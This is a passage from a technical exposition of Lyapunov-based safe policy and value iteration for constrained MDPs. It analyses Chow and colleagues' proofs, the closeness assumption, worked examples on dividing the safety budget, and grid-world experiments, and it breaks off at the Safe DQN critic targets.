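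$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi_{k+1},c}[C_{\pi_k}](x)\;\le\; C_{\pi_k}(x)\quad\text{at every } x.$$

Following the new policy for one step and then the old one is therefore no worse than following the old one throughout. As in the feasibility proof, further applications of the operator cannot raise the result, and they converge to $C_{\pi_{k+1}}$. Hence $C_{\pi_{k+1}}(x)\le C_{\pi_k}(x)$ at every state $x$, not only the initial one.

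The safety cost may rise from one iteration to the next, as it did in the example, as long as it stays below $L$.

### Convergence without optimality

The task cost from each state never rises from one iteration to the next, and it cannot fall below the lowest cost achievable without the safety constraint, so it converges. The policies may not converge, because when two actions are equally good, a linear program may return one at this iteration and the other at the next.

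Chow and colleagues therefore prove policy convergence only for a modified version of SPI. This version adds a strictly concave term to the program for $\varepsilon$ and a strictly convex term to the policy update. These terms, called regularisers, make each solution unique. Chow and colleagues explain that the regularisers are mainly for breaking ties, and they give a small entropy term as the standard example. An entropy term favours policies that spread probability over several actions.

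A regulariser slightly weakens the improvement guarantee, because the update may accept a higher task cost in exchange for a more random policy. With a weight $\tau$ on the entropy and $|A|$ actions, the increase is at most $\tau\log|A|$ per step. For four actions and $\tau=0.001$, the total increase over a 200-step trip is at most 0.28. The convergence proof, however, relies on the task cost never rising, so a strict version would have to count the regulariser as part of the task cost. The proof also starts from the point at which improvement stops, but in the fork example the improvements keep shrinking without stopping.

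Even when SPI converges, the limit need not be optimal. In the fork example with the constant auxiliary cost, the probabilities of turning left approach 0.675 at the first fork and 0.222 at the second, with an expected trip of 7.0 minutes. The best feasible policy always turns left at the first fork and turns left with probability 0.15 at the second. It has the same safety cost and an expected trip of 5.7 minutes. SPI does not reach it because, once the budget is used up, no update can make one fork riskier while making the other safer. If SPI instead uses the linear program's own solution for $\varepsilon$, it stays at the starting policy, which has an expected trip of 9.58 minutes. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that neither SPI nor SVI has an optimality guarantee, but report that both often return near-optimal policies in practice.

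### Safe value iteration

SPI computes the exact task cost of each policy before changing it. SVI keeps a running estimate $Q_k(x,a)$ instead and improves it with one Bellman update per iteration. It first finds the lowest estimated task cost that an allowed policy can achieve at each state,

$$V_k(x)=\min_{\pi\in\mathcal{F}_k(x)}\sum_{a}\pi(a|x)\,Q_k(x,a),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_k(x)$ is the set of action probabilities at $x$ that satisfy the current Lyapunov condition. The probabilities that attain the minimum at each state form the policy $\pi_k$. The new estimate adds the cost of the present step to the expected value of $V_k$ at the next state $x'$:

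$$Q_{k+1}(x,a)=c(x,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_k(x')\,\big|\,x,a\big].$$ SVI then takes $\pi_k$ as the baseline, solves the program for the auxiliary cost again and computes a new Lyapunov function.

SVI estimates only the task cost. It still evaluates the safety cost of each policy in full, since otherwise $L$ might not be a valid Lyapunov function. An inaccurate $Q_k$ can therefore make the policy slow but not infeasible.

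Chow and colleagues prove feasibility and convergence for SVI, but not that each policy is at least as good as the last. The argument for SPI fails here because $Q_k$ is generally not the task cost of the current policy. Suppose the estimates start at zero and every move costs 1. After one iteration, all moves have the same estimated cost, and after two, only those that lead straight to the goal have a lower one. Information about the goal spreads back by one step per iteration, so a robot that starts 40 moves away may get a worse policy from one iteration to the next until that information reaches its starting state.

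The convergence proof for SVI is weaker than the proposition suggests. It splits the total task cost into the cost of the first $K$ steps and the remaining cost, which vanishes as $K$ grows because the episode will have ended. The estimate after many iterations therefore matches the expected cost of running the policies that SVI produced, with a different policy at each step. If the set of allowed policies were fixed, the standard theory of value iteration would also guarantee that the estimates converge. But SVI changes the set whenever it recomputes $L$, and the proof does not show that these changes vanish.

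The proof for SVI also lacks a justification for its claim that the first policy is feasible. SVI takes an initial $Q_0$ and an initial Lyapunov function with $\varepsilon_0=0$, but no initial policy. With no auxiliary cost, this Lyapunov function is the safety value function of some baseline policy, which the algorithm does not specify. If that baseline is feasible, so is the first policy. Otherwise $L(x_0)$ exceeds the budget, and the Lyapunov condition only keeps the first policy's safety cost below $L(x_0)$.

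SVI therefore needs a feasible baseline, like SPI. In their planning experiments, Chow and colleagues used the policy with the lowest possible safety cost as the baseline for every method. The first iteration of SVI has no auxiliary cost, so the algorithm can use the unused budget only from the second iteration.

### Computation

The table lists the complexity Chow and colleagues give for each part of the computation, with $|X|$ non-terminal states and $|A|$ actions. The last column gives the results for their 25 by 25 grid, rounded to 625 states, with four actions and a limit of 200 steps. These results are rough because orders of growth leave out constant factors.

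| Computation | Stated order | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Small linear programs, per iteration | $\lvert X\rvert\lvert A\rvert^2(\lvert A\rvert+2)$ | 60,000 |
| Policy evaluation in SPI, per iteration | $\bar T\lvert X\rvert^2$ | 78 million |
| Update of $Q$ in SVI, per iteration | $\lvert A\rvert^2\lvert X\rvert^2$ | 6 million |
| Exact linear program, once | $\lvert X\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert^3$ | 16 billion |

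By this count, the exact linear program takes as much work as about 200 iterations of SPI. The figure for SVI looks much better, but it omits evaluating each policy's safety cost, which takes about as long as evaluating its task cost. Chow and colleagues' total for $K$ iterations of either algorithm, $K|X||A|^3+K|X|^2|A|^2$, also omits the policy evaluation term, which is the largest on this grid.

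The comparison therefore depends on the number of iterations, $K$. Chow and colleagues give worst cases of order $\bar T$ for SVI and $|X||A|\bar T\log\bar T$ for SPI. On the grid, the SPI figure is more than two million, and with that many iterations SPI would be far slower than the exact program. Both figures come from the literature on ordinary value and policy iteration, where the set of allowed policies does not change between iterations, so it is unclear whether the figures apply here. Chow and colleagues base their claim that SPI and SVI are faster on the observation that $K$ is small in practice, such as about 60 for SPI on a 60 by 60 grid.

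### Where the first feasible policy comes from

Chow and colleagues assume a feasible baseline "without loss of generality" and suggest finding one by minimising the safety cost alone. If the transition probabilities are known, this is an ordinary MDP with $d$ as its only cost, and standard value or policy iteration solves it. If even the safest policy exceeds the budget, no feasible policy exists. The safest policy may be very slow, but SPI only needs its starting point to be feasible.

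An agent that does not know the transition probabilities must also learn this first policy. It has to try actions to find out which are dangerous, and until then it cannot be sure that its policy is feasible. A general method for CMDPs could find the first policy, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) points out that several of these methods violate the constraints during training. Using one of them would only move the violations into a preliminary phase.

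The agent's safety guarantees also depend on its prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) studies agents that start without knowing the transition probabilities. If the agent knows a policy whose safety cost is strictly below the budget, it can learn with zero violation, with high probability. If it knows such a policy's safety cost but not the policy itself, the guarantee weakens to a bound on the violation.

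Strict feasibility can also require much more data. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), an agent can learn a near-optimal policy that may slightly exceed the budget in about as many episodes as it would need without a constraint. If the final policy must stay within the budget, the stated number of episodes grows by a factor of about $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\zeta$ is a constant that measures the size of the feasible region. The guarantee covers only the final policy, not the policies the agent runs while learning.

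A baseline policy can also come from a human demonstration or an existing controller. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) stress in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* that such a policy may violate the constraints, since its designer may have had other requirements in mind. Their algorithm uses the baseline as guidance. It alternates between improving the task reward, moving closer to the baseline and projecting the policy onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraints.

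SPI cannot start from an infeasible policy, because the linear program for $\varepsilon$ then has no solution. In versions with neural networks, errors can push a policy over the budget during training, so in 2019 Chow and colleagues added a safeguard update that lowers the safety cost.

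## What the choice of Lyapunov function costs in performance

SPI keeps every policy within the budget, but its final policy can be much worse than the best one the budget allows. In the example with two forks, the final policy had an expected trip of 7.0 minutes when 5.7 were possible. This happens because the auxiliary cost $\varepsilon$ divides the unused budget among the states without regard to how much each state's share could reduce the task cost. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable auxiliary cost lets dynamic programming find the optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to it. As a short calculation below shows, their closeness condition holds only if the baseline is already optimal or the budget makes no difference to the lowest achievable task cost.

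### A two-step example

Suppose a trip has two steps, the first in state A and the second in state B. In each state the agent can take a risky action, with a safety cost of 1 and a task cost of 0, or a safe action, with no safety cost and a task cost of 1 in A and 3 in B. As in the example of the robot on the track, the safety cost depends on the action. The safety budget is 1. The baseline always takes the safe action, so its task cost is 4 and it uses none of the budget.

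Both actions lead to the same next state, so the future allowance cancels from the linear constraint. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the new probabilities of the risky action in A and B, the constraints are $p_A\le\varepsilon(A)$ and $p_B\le\varepsilon(B)$. The agent visits each state exactly once, so any split with $\varepsilon(A)+\varepsilon(B)\le1$ fits the budget. The new task cost is $(1-p_A)+3(1-p_B)$.

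| $\varepsilon(A)$ | $\varepsilon(B)$ | Task cost after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the optimum, because one unit of safety cost reduces the task cost by 3 in B and only 1 in A. But the linear program for $\varepsilon$ has the same objective value for all three rows, because the auxiliary costs add up to 1 in each row and the task cost does not appear in the program. The simpler rule, a constant auxiliary cost, gives the even split and therefore twice the optimal task cost.

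Further iterations of SPI don't improve the policy. After any of these updates the expected safety cost is exactly 1, so nothing is left to distribute and the next auxiliary cost is zero. $L$ is then the safety value function of the current policy. For the even split, this function is 0.5 at B, so $p_B$ cannot rise above 0.5. Neither can $p_A$, so SPI keeps returning the same policy.

### Why the states cannot trade

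To get from the even split to the optimum, the agent would have to take less risk in A and more in B, keeping the total safety cost at 1. But SPI checks each state separately, and the change would exceed the allowance at B. As in the fork example, once the budget is used up, SPI can move risk between states only after an update lowers the total safety cost and frees part of the budget.

We can measure the loss by how much task cost the agent would save at each state for one more unit of safety cost. In the two-step example, this rate is 1 at A and 3 at B. At SPI's stopping point in the fork example, the robot turns left with probability 0.675 at the first fork and 0.222 at the second. Turning left at the second fork saves two minutes and adds one obstacle touch, a rate of 2 minutes per touch. Turning left at the first fork saves 4.44 minutes on average and adds only 0.222 expected touches,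 a rate of 20 minutes per touch. The optimal policy therefore always turns left at the first fork and turns left less often than SPI's policy at the second.

If one rate $\lambda$ fits every state, the policy is optimal. Let $Q_D(x,a)$ be the expected safety cost of taking action $a$ once and following the current policy $\pi_k$ afterwards. Suppose that no action at any state has a lower $Q_c+\lambda Q_D$ than the current policy has on average. Then $\pi_k$ is optimal for the ordinary MDP with cost $c+\lambda d$. If it also uses the whole budget, every feasible policy $\pi$ satisfies

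$$C_\pi(x_0)\;\ge\; C_\pi(x_0)+\lambda\big(D_\pi(x_0)-d_0\big)\;\ge\; C_{\pi_k}(x_0)+\lambda\big(D_{\pi_k}(x_0)-d_0\big)\;=\;C_{\pi_k}(x_0).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi$ is feasible, and the second because $\pi_k$ minimises the combined cost. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) prove a similar condition for long-run average problems in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. SPI already computes $Q_c$ and the safety values, so checking for a common rate takes little extra computation. The check fails for the even split, where A needs a rate of 1 and B needs a rate of 3.

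A different auxiliary cost would have avoided the problem at the forks. With $\varepsilon=0.135$ at the first fork, 0.05 at the second and 0 at the obstacle, the auxiliary cost of a baseline trip is $0.135+0.1\times0.05=0.14$, which equals the unused budget. The allowance is then 0.15 at both forks. The robot may always turn left at the first fork and turn left with probability 0.15 at the second, so SPI reaches the optimal 5.7 minutes in one update.

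With discounting, raising a constant auxiliary cost can only loosen the linear constraints, because it adds the same amount to $L$ at every state. But when the auxiliary cost varies between states, raising it can rule out policies. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.09 at the first fork and zero elsewhere. The allowance is then 0.1 at both forks, and the robot may always turn left at the first. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 at the second fork keeps the total within the budget, but increases the allowance to 0.3 there and to 0.12 at the first fork. The condition at the first fork becomes $0.3\,p\le0.12$, so the robot may turn left there at most 40 per cent of the time.

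### What recomputing the Lyapunov function recovers

Because SPI recomputes $L$ from each new policy, it can distribute the budget that the last update left unused. This works well when some states cannot use their share. Suppose state A in the two-step example has only the safe action. The even split still gives A half the budget, which it cannot use, and the first update raises $p_B$ to 0.5. Each later iteration gives B half of what is still unused, so $p_B$ goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1, while the task cost falls from 2.5 to 1.75 to 1.375 and approaches the optimum of 1.

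Recovery can be slow on longer trips. If a trip has 50 steps and only five of them offer a choice, a constant auxiliary cost gives a tenth of the unused budget to the states that can use it. If those states always use their full share, each iteration leaves 90 per cent of the remaining budget unused, and the agent needs 22 iterations to use nine tenths of the original amount. The same mechanism helps when an update finds actions that are faster and safer, because these lower the total safety cost and free budget for other states.

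Recomputing does not help when a state has used its share of the budget for a small saving. In the original example, A uses its half to save 0.5, when B could have saved 1.5 with it. The whole budget is in use, so nothing is left to redistribute. How much SPI loses on a given problem therefore depends on which states can use the budget early on and how much they save with it.

The per-step rule from two sections ago, which gives every step the same share $d_0/\bar T$, has no such mechanism. If we add the step number to the state, this rule is a Lyapunov condition with an allowance that starts at $d_0$ and falls by $d_0/\bar T$ at each step, wherever the agent is. In the two-step example, the share is 0.5 and the task cost is 2, the same as with the even split. But if A offers only the safe action, the rule still limits $p_B$ to 0.5, and the task cost stays at 2.5. Chow and colleagues note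 that dynamic programming solves this restricted problem exactly, so all the loss comes from the restriction.

They also describe another surrogate, from a 1998 paper by Gábor and Kalmár. It replaces the safety value function with an upper bound $V$ that solves

$$V(x)=\sum_a\pi(a|x)\max\Big\{d_0,\;d(x)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)V(x')\Big\}$$

and accepts a policy if $V(x_0)\le d_0$. Because $V$ is at least $d_0$ at every non-terminal state, any extra safety cost before the end pushes it over the limit. On trips of fixed length, the agent may therefore incur safety cost only in the last step. In the two-step example this happens to give the optimum, because B comes last. If B came first, the agent would have to take the safe action there and would end with a task cost of 3.

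The exact linear program has none of these difficulties. Its only limit on risk in the two-step example is $\rho(A,\text{risky})+\rho(B,\text{risky})\le1$, so it can move the whole budget to B. It also has an optimal solution that randomises in at most one state. The program has one balance equation for each state and one budget constraint, so some optimal solution has at most one more positive variable than there are states. Each visited state needs at least one positive variable, so only one state can have two. An SPI solution that randomises in several states, as the even split does, is often a sign that the budget is badly divided among the states.

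### The auxiliary cost that fits the optimal policy

Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the CMDP and $D^*$ its safety value function. Lemma 1 of Chow and colleagues shows that some auxiliary cost turns the baseline's Lyapunov function into exactly $D^*$. To find it, we set $L=D^*$ in the Bellman equation $L(x)=\mathcal{T}_{\pi_B,d}[L](x)+\varepsilon(x)$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. Since $D^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation of its own policy, this gives

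$$\varepsilon(x)=\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,D^*(x').$$

The auxiliary cost is positive where the optimal policy leads to a riskier future than the baseline and negative where it leads to a safer one. The paper's formula swaps the two policies, which reverses the sign but does not affect the bound that follows.

Negative auxiliary costs make the trade possible. If the baseline in the two-step example is the even split, the optimal policy has an expected safety cost of 1 from both A and B. Lemma 1 then gives an auxiliary cost of $-0.5$ at A and $+0.5$ at B, which moves half the budget from A to B. SPI rules this out by requiring $\varepsilon\ge0$.

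Allowing $\varepsilon$ to be negative would not endanger feasibility, because the proof that an induced policy stays within the budget never uses the baseline. But it would break the proof of improvement, which requires the old policy to be among the candidates at every state. A negative $\varepsilon(A)$ excludes it at A. In the example, taking the safe action in A and then following the old policy has a task cost of 2.5, compared with 2 for the old policy. Making the change at B as well lowers the cost to 1, but SPI never makes this combined change because it judges the change at each state separately against the old policy.

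Chow and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that the resulting function is a Lyapunov function for the baseline, but this holds only if $\varepsilon$ is non-negative everywhere. For the even split, no valid Lyapunov function allows the optimal policy. Always taking the risky action in B requires $L(B)\ge1$. The baseline's condition at A then requires $L(A)\ge0.5+1=1.5$, which exceeds the budget. In the main text of their 2019 paper, they nevertheless write that a non-negative auxiliary cost suffices "without loss of optimality". In the appendix, they add the assumption under which the 2018 theorem holds.

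Because $\varepsilon$ depends on $\pi^*$, the 2018 paper replaces it with an upper bound,

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=2\,\bar T D_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest safety cost of a single step and $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ is the total variation distance between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_B$ at $x$, half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. The product $\bar TD_{\max}$ is the most that a trip could ever cost. Since $\varepsilon^*$ is non-negative and at least as large as $\varepsilon$, the Lyapunov function $L_{\varepsilon^*}$ lies above both the baseline's safety value function and that of the optimal policy.

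Two theorems follow, both under an assumption that the baseline is close to $\pi^*$. By Theorem 1, $L_{\varepsilon^*}$ then stays within the budget at the start state, and $\pi^*$ is one of its induced policies. Theorem 2 turns this into an algorithm. It defines a safe Bellman operator,

$$\mathcal{T}[V](x)=\min_{\pi\in\mathcal{F}(x)}\mathcal{T}_{\pi,c}[V](x),$$

where $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains the action probabilities that satisfy the Lyapunov condition for $L_{\varepsilon^*}$ at $x$. The operator has a unique fixed point $V^*$, and $V^*(x_0)$ is the optimal task cost of the CMDP. The proof has two halves. The policy that attains the minimum at every state is feasible, so its task cost cannot be below the optimum. But $\pi^*$ is also among the candidates at every state, so the minimum cannot be above the optimum either.

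The same dynamic programming works for any fixed Lyapunov function and finds the best of the policies that function induces. The closeness assumption only ensures that $\pi^*$ is among them. Taking $L=D^*$ would also ensure this, with no assumption about the baseline, but $D^*$ is known only once the problem has been solved.

### How close the baseline has to be

Assumption 1 of the 2018 paper requires

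$$\max_x\varepsilon^*(x)\;\le\;D_{\max}\min\left\{\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\bar TD_{\max}},\;\frac{\bar TD_{\max}-\bar D}{\bar TD_{\max}+\bar D}\right\},$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest expected safety cost that any policy has from any state. The first term keeps $L_{\varepsilon^*}(x_0)$ within the budget. If no step adds more than $1/\bar T$ of the unused budget, a trip of at most $\bar T$ steps cannot add more than all of it. The second term ensures that $\pi^*$ meets the Lyapunov condition at every state. It is zero if some policy can incur the maximum safety cost at every step of a full-length trip, as in the two-step example, where the agent can take the risky action twice. The baseline must then equal $\pi^*$.

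Checking the assumption requires knowing the distance to $\pi^*$, the policy the method is supposed to find. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, told Chow and colleagues that the condition could not be verified computationally, and still had reservations about the strong assumptions after reading their response. Chow and colleagues concede in the paper that verification is challenging without a good estimate of the distance.

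The required distance is also very small. On the 25 by 25 grid, with its budget of 5 and limit of 200 steps, the first term would restrict even a baseline that never touched an obstacle to a total variation distance of

$$\frac{5}{2\times200^2}=0.0000625$$

at every state. Two policies this close would choose different actions at most once in 16,000 steps, if we matched their random choices as well as possible. Where both policies are deterministic, the distance is either 0 or 1, so they would have to agree exactly.

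A second reviewer pointed out that assuming a maximum trip length rules out loops. If the agent can return to a state with positive probability, it can do so repeatedly, and no fixed limit holds with certainty. A robot that can move back and forth on a grid therefore violates the assumption unless the state includes the number of steps taken. With this counter, a time limit bounds the trip length, but the baseline then has to be close to $\pi^*$ at every position and every time step. The reviewer asked Chow and colleagues to separate the theory clearly from the experiments, which did not seem to satisfy the assumption.

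The first term of the assumption also limits how much budget the optimal policy can use. The factor of 2 in $\varepsilon^*$ is unnecessarily large. If the optimal policy moves a total probability of 0.1 from safe actions to risky ones, the absolute differences add up to 0.2, but the expected future safety cost rises by at most 0.1 times the largest possible total. In general, the expected future safety cost after an action lies between 0 and $\bar TD_{\max}$, so

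$$\varepsilon(x)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(x)\,\bar TD_{\max}\;=\;\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^*(x).$$

By Lemma 1, the optimal policy's safety cost is the baseline's plus the auxiliary cost $\varepsilon$ accumulated along the baseline's trips. Combining this with the first term of the assumption gives

$$\begin{aligned}
D^*(x_0)&=D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\varepsilon(x_t)\Big]\\
&\le D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\tfrac12\,\bar T\max_x\varepsilon^*(x)\\
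&\le D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\tfrac12\big(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the midpoint between the baseline's safety cost and the budget. For example, if the baseline has a safety cost of 1 and the budget is 5, the optimal policy cannot have a safety cost above 3.

If the baseline uses the whole budget, the first term of the assumption is zero, so $\varepsilon^*$ is zero at every state and the baseline is already the optimal policy. Otherwise the midpoint is strictly below $d_0$, so the optimal policy leaves some of the budget unused.

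An optimal policy $\pi^*$ with unused safety budget is also optimal without the constraint. Suppose some other policy $\pi'$, feasible or not, had a lower task cost. Let $\rho^*$ and $\rho'$ be the occupancy measures of $\pi^*$ and $\pi'$. The mixture $(1-\alpha)\rho^*+\alpha\rho'$ satisfies the balance equations because they are linear, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's safety cost is $(1-\alpha)D^*(x_0)+\alpha D_{\pi'}(x_0)$, which is within the budget if $\alpha$ is small enough. Its task cost is lower than that of $\pi^*$ for any positive $\alpha$, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi^*$.

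Assumption 1 therefore holds only if the baseline is already optimal or if no policy, even one that exceeds the budget, has a lower task cost than $\pi^*$. In the second case, other policies with the same task cost may still exceed the budget. The discounted version in the 2019 paper has the same consequence, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\bar T$.

This also weakens one of Chow and colleagues' arguments for recomputing $L$. They reason that once SPI's current policy is close enough to an optimal one, Theorem 1 guarantees that the next set of induced policies contains an optimal policy. But the allowed distance shrinks with the unused budget, so on a problem where the budget limits performance, only an optimal policy meets the closeness assumption. Theorem 1 also applies to $L_{\varepsilon^*}$, whereas SPI builds its Lyapunov function from a different auxiliary cost. The support for near-optimal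 performance on such problems therefore comes from the grid-world experiments.

The 2018 appendix contains a performance bound for SPI without Assumption 1. The bound is $\bar TC_{\max}$ minus the starting policy's value and the sum of the guaranteed improvements over the iterations, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest one-step task cost. These signs suit a problem that maximises a reward. For a cost, the same reasoning bounds the distance from the optimum by the starting task cost minus the total guaranteed improvement, taking zero as the lowest possible cost. In the two-step example with the even split, the error term outweighs the predicted improvement, so the guaranteed improvement is zero and the bound is 4, while the actual distance from the optimum is 1.

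### Bellman's principle under a constraint

Chow and colleagues write that Theorem 2 is, to their knowledge, the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs to Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches later. In 2019 they wrote that the result connects the two, but did not call it the first to do so.

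Chong and colleagues retell Haviv's 1996 example of a CMDP that violates Bellman's principle of optimality. An agent starts in state $x$. With probability one half, it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where it chooses between a region that pays 10 dollars per step and one that pays 20. In the region that pays 20, it spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states. The constraint limits the expected share of time in bad states to 12.5 per cent.

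From $x$, choosing the more profitable region gives an expected share of $0.5\times(0.2+0.1)=0.15$, which exceeds the limit of $0.125$, so the agent has to choose the other region. An agent that started at $y$ with the same limit would choose the more profitable region, because the expected share from there is only $0.1$. The optimal policy from $x$ is therefore not optimal from $y$.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the limit at each state. In the example, the unlucky half of the trips uses $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ of the 0.125 allowed, which leaves 0.025 for the half that reaches $y$. The limit at $y$ is therefore $0.025/0.5$, or 5 per cent, and the agent's choice is optimal under that limit. For long-run averages, and under conditions that include a multiplier like $\lambda$ above, Chong and colleagues prove that an optimal policy remains optimal at each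 state it can reach if the limit there accounts for what the policy does elsewhere. They cite a 2000 paper by Piunovskiy and Mao, *Constrained Markovian decision processes: The dynamic programming approach*.

The adjusted limit has the same role as the allowance $L(x)$. If $L=D^*$, the allowance at each state equals the optimal policy's expected constraint cost from that state onward. In the fork example, this is 0.15 at the second fork, which is the whole budget because the optimal policy always reaches that fork.

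Chow and colleagues' own appendix describes another link to Bellman's principle, taken from Altman's work. Once the optimal multiplier is known, the Lagrangian problem is an ordinary MDP with its own Bellman equation, so the claim of a first connection is too broad. Theorem 2 differs from these results because it uses a Bellman equation for the task cost alone and expresses the constraint as a set of allowed action probabilities at each state. But under Assumption 1, the unconstrained Bellman equation gives the same optimal task cost from the start state unless the baseline is already optimal.

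Chong and colleagues also show that trading risk freely between states can have strange results. In one example, a person enters a lottery and wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30 per cent. This limit stops someone who loses from buying a yacht, which would raise the share to 40 per cent. But if the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal plan for a winner is to squander the money, because winning is so unlikely that ruin afterwards hardly affects the average. The exact solution of a CMDP accepts high risk in such rare states whenever this lowers the task cost.

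Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold on every trajectory with probability one. In his example, no policy can meet that requirement, because half the trips end in the unlucky region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues instead suggest separate limits for the regions that the agent's decisions can influence. The agent at $y$ may then choose the more profitable region, whether it started at $y$ or came from $x$.

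## Grid-world experiments with exact and learned value functions

Since SPI is not guaranteed to come near the best feasible policy, Chow and colleagues measured how close it comes in a small grid world. They first gave the algorithms the exact transition probabilities, then tested neural-network versions that learned from experience.

### The test

The grid has 25 by 25 cells, or 625 states. A robot starts in one corner and has to reach a goal at a random position on the opposite side. Each move has a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000. The robot can drive over obstacles, but each step on one has a safety cost of 1. With probability 0.05, noise sends it to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. Each trip lasts at most 200 steps. The standard budget is 5, obstacles normally cover 30 per cent of the grid, and each result is an average over 20 trials.

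The goal is between 24 and 48 moves away, 36 on average, so a direct trip has a return (reward minus move penalties) of about 950 to 975. A robot that takes all 200 steps to arrive still gets 800, and one that never arrives gets −200. The average return therefore mostly reflects how often the robot arrives. An average of 500, for example, means about four trips in ten fail.

A robot that took a shortest route and ignored the obstacles would touch about ten of them at the standard density, twice the budget of five. Below a density of about 14 per cent, it would touch fewer than five on average, so the budget would hardly restrict it. Results at the lowest densities are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles the constraint.

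### Results with a known model

Chow and colleagues varied the obstacle density from 0 to 50 per cent and compared SPI and SVI with the exact linear program, the Lagrangian method and two surrogates, which replace the budget with a stricter condition that dynamic programming can handle. They ran each surrogate with both value iteration and policy iteration. Every method started from the policy with the lowest safety cost.

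| Method | Safety cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| SPI | Within budget at every density | Good at every density |
| SVI | Within budget at every density | Near-optimal at low density, worse as density grows |
| Per-step surrogate | Within budget | Close to the baseline |
| Supermartingale surrogate | Within budget | Close to the baseline |
| Lagrangian method | Over budget at high density | Near-optimal in most settings |
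| Exact linear program | Within budget | Optimal |

The theory guarantees that SPI stays within the budget when the model is known, so the safety column mainly confirms that the code works. The return column is more informative because no theorem predicts the returns. Chow and colleagues plot the returns as curves with 80 per cent confidence intervals, which are about a third narrower than the usual 95 per cent intervals.

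The per-step surrogate limits each move to a 2.5 per cent chance of landing on an obstacle, but noise alone can push the chance above that limit. If a random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, a robot with obstacles on three sides has a 3.75 per cent chance of hitting one even when it steers towards the free cell.

The supermartingale surrogate comes from Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They studied problems with several criteria in a fixed order of importance, where a second criterion decides between solutions equally good on the first. Chow and colleagues' version puts safety first by finding the policies that minimise $V$, the upper bound on the safety value function from the previous section, and then picking the one with the lowest task cost. If the smallest possible $V(x_0)$ is at most $d_0$, these policies are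 feasible.

In the noisy grid, this condition almost never holds, because any possible safety cost before the last step pushes $V(x_0)$ above $d_0$. Random moves create that possibility, since they have a small probability of carrying the robot onto an obstacle. Ignoring the time limit, the smallest $V$ at a cell away from the goal is exactly $d_0$ plus the lowest expected number of obstacle touches before the robot arrives next to the goal. Minimising $V$ is therefore almost the same as minimising the safety cost, which the baseline already does. That would explain why the surrogate stayed within budget and barely improved on the baseline.

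Chow and colleagues attribute the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical issues, but the method also has a more basic problem. For a fixed multiplier, dynamic programming can always return a policy that doesn't randomise. In the two-route example from the first section, a low multiplier gives the short route and a high one gives the long route. The best policy chooses between them by coin flip, but an algorithm that adjusts the multiplier may keep switching from one route to the other. This problem does not arise when obstacles are sparse, because the right multiplier is then zero.

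Chow and colleagues also attribute SVI's decline at high densities to numerical instability. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is how SVI divides the budget. Its first policies rely on poor task-cost estimates, so they may use the budget where it saves little time, and later iterations may be unable to move it elsewhere.

### Computing time

Chow and colleagues measured running times on a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells. Each iteration of SPI or SVI took about 25 seconds to update the policy at all 3,600 states. SPI needed 60 iterations (25 minutes) and SVI about 200 (83 minutes). The exact linear program took over 9,500 seconds (158 minutes), about six times as long as SPI and twice as long as SVI.

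These times depend heavily on the software. Chow and colleagues solved the small linear programs with SciPy's open-source `linprog` and presumably used it for the exact program too. At 25 seconds for 3,600 states, each small program took about 7 milliseconds, although it has only four unknowns. Some optimal solution uses at most two actions, so code could find it by checking the four single actions and the six pairs. That should take well under a millisecond, so SPI could have been much faster.

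The exact program could also be solved faster with a solver designed for sparse matrices. It has 14,400 unknowns and 3,600 balance equations, and each unknown appears in at most five equations, one for the robot's present cell and one for each neighbour. Only about 0.14 per cent of the entries in the equation matrix are therefore non-zero. The cubic growth that Chow and colleagues quote for the exact program does not account for this sparsity. The measured ratio applies to their software on this one grid in 2018, and a different solver could have reversed the order.

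### Safe DQN and safe DPI

The learned versions work without the transition probabilities. Safe DQN builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Safe DPI follows the steps of policy iteration. Both store the robot's experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it.

They use three critics. $Q_c$ estimates the remaining task cost, $Q_D$ the remaining safety cost and $Q_T$ the number of steps left in the trip. After a move from $x$ to $x'$, training pulls $Q_D(x,a)$ and $Q_T(x,a)$ towards the targets

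$$d(x)+\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,Q_D(x',a')\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,Q_T(x',a'),$$

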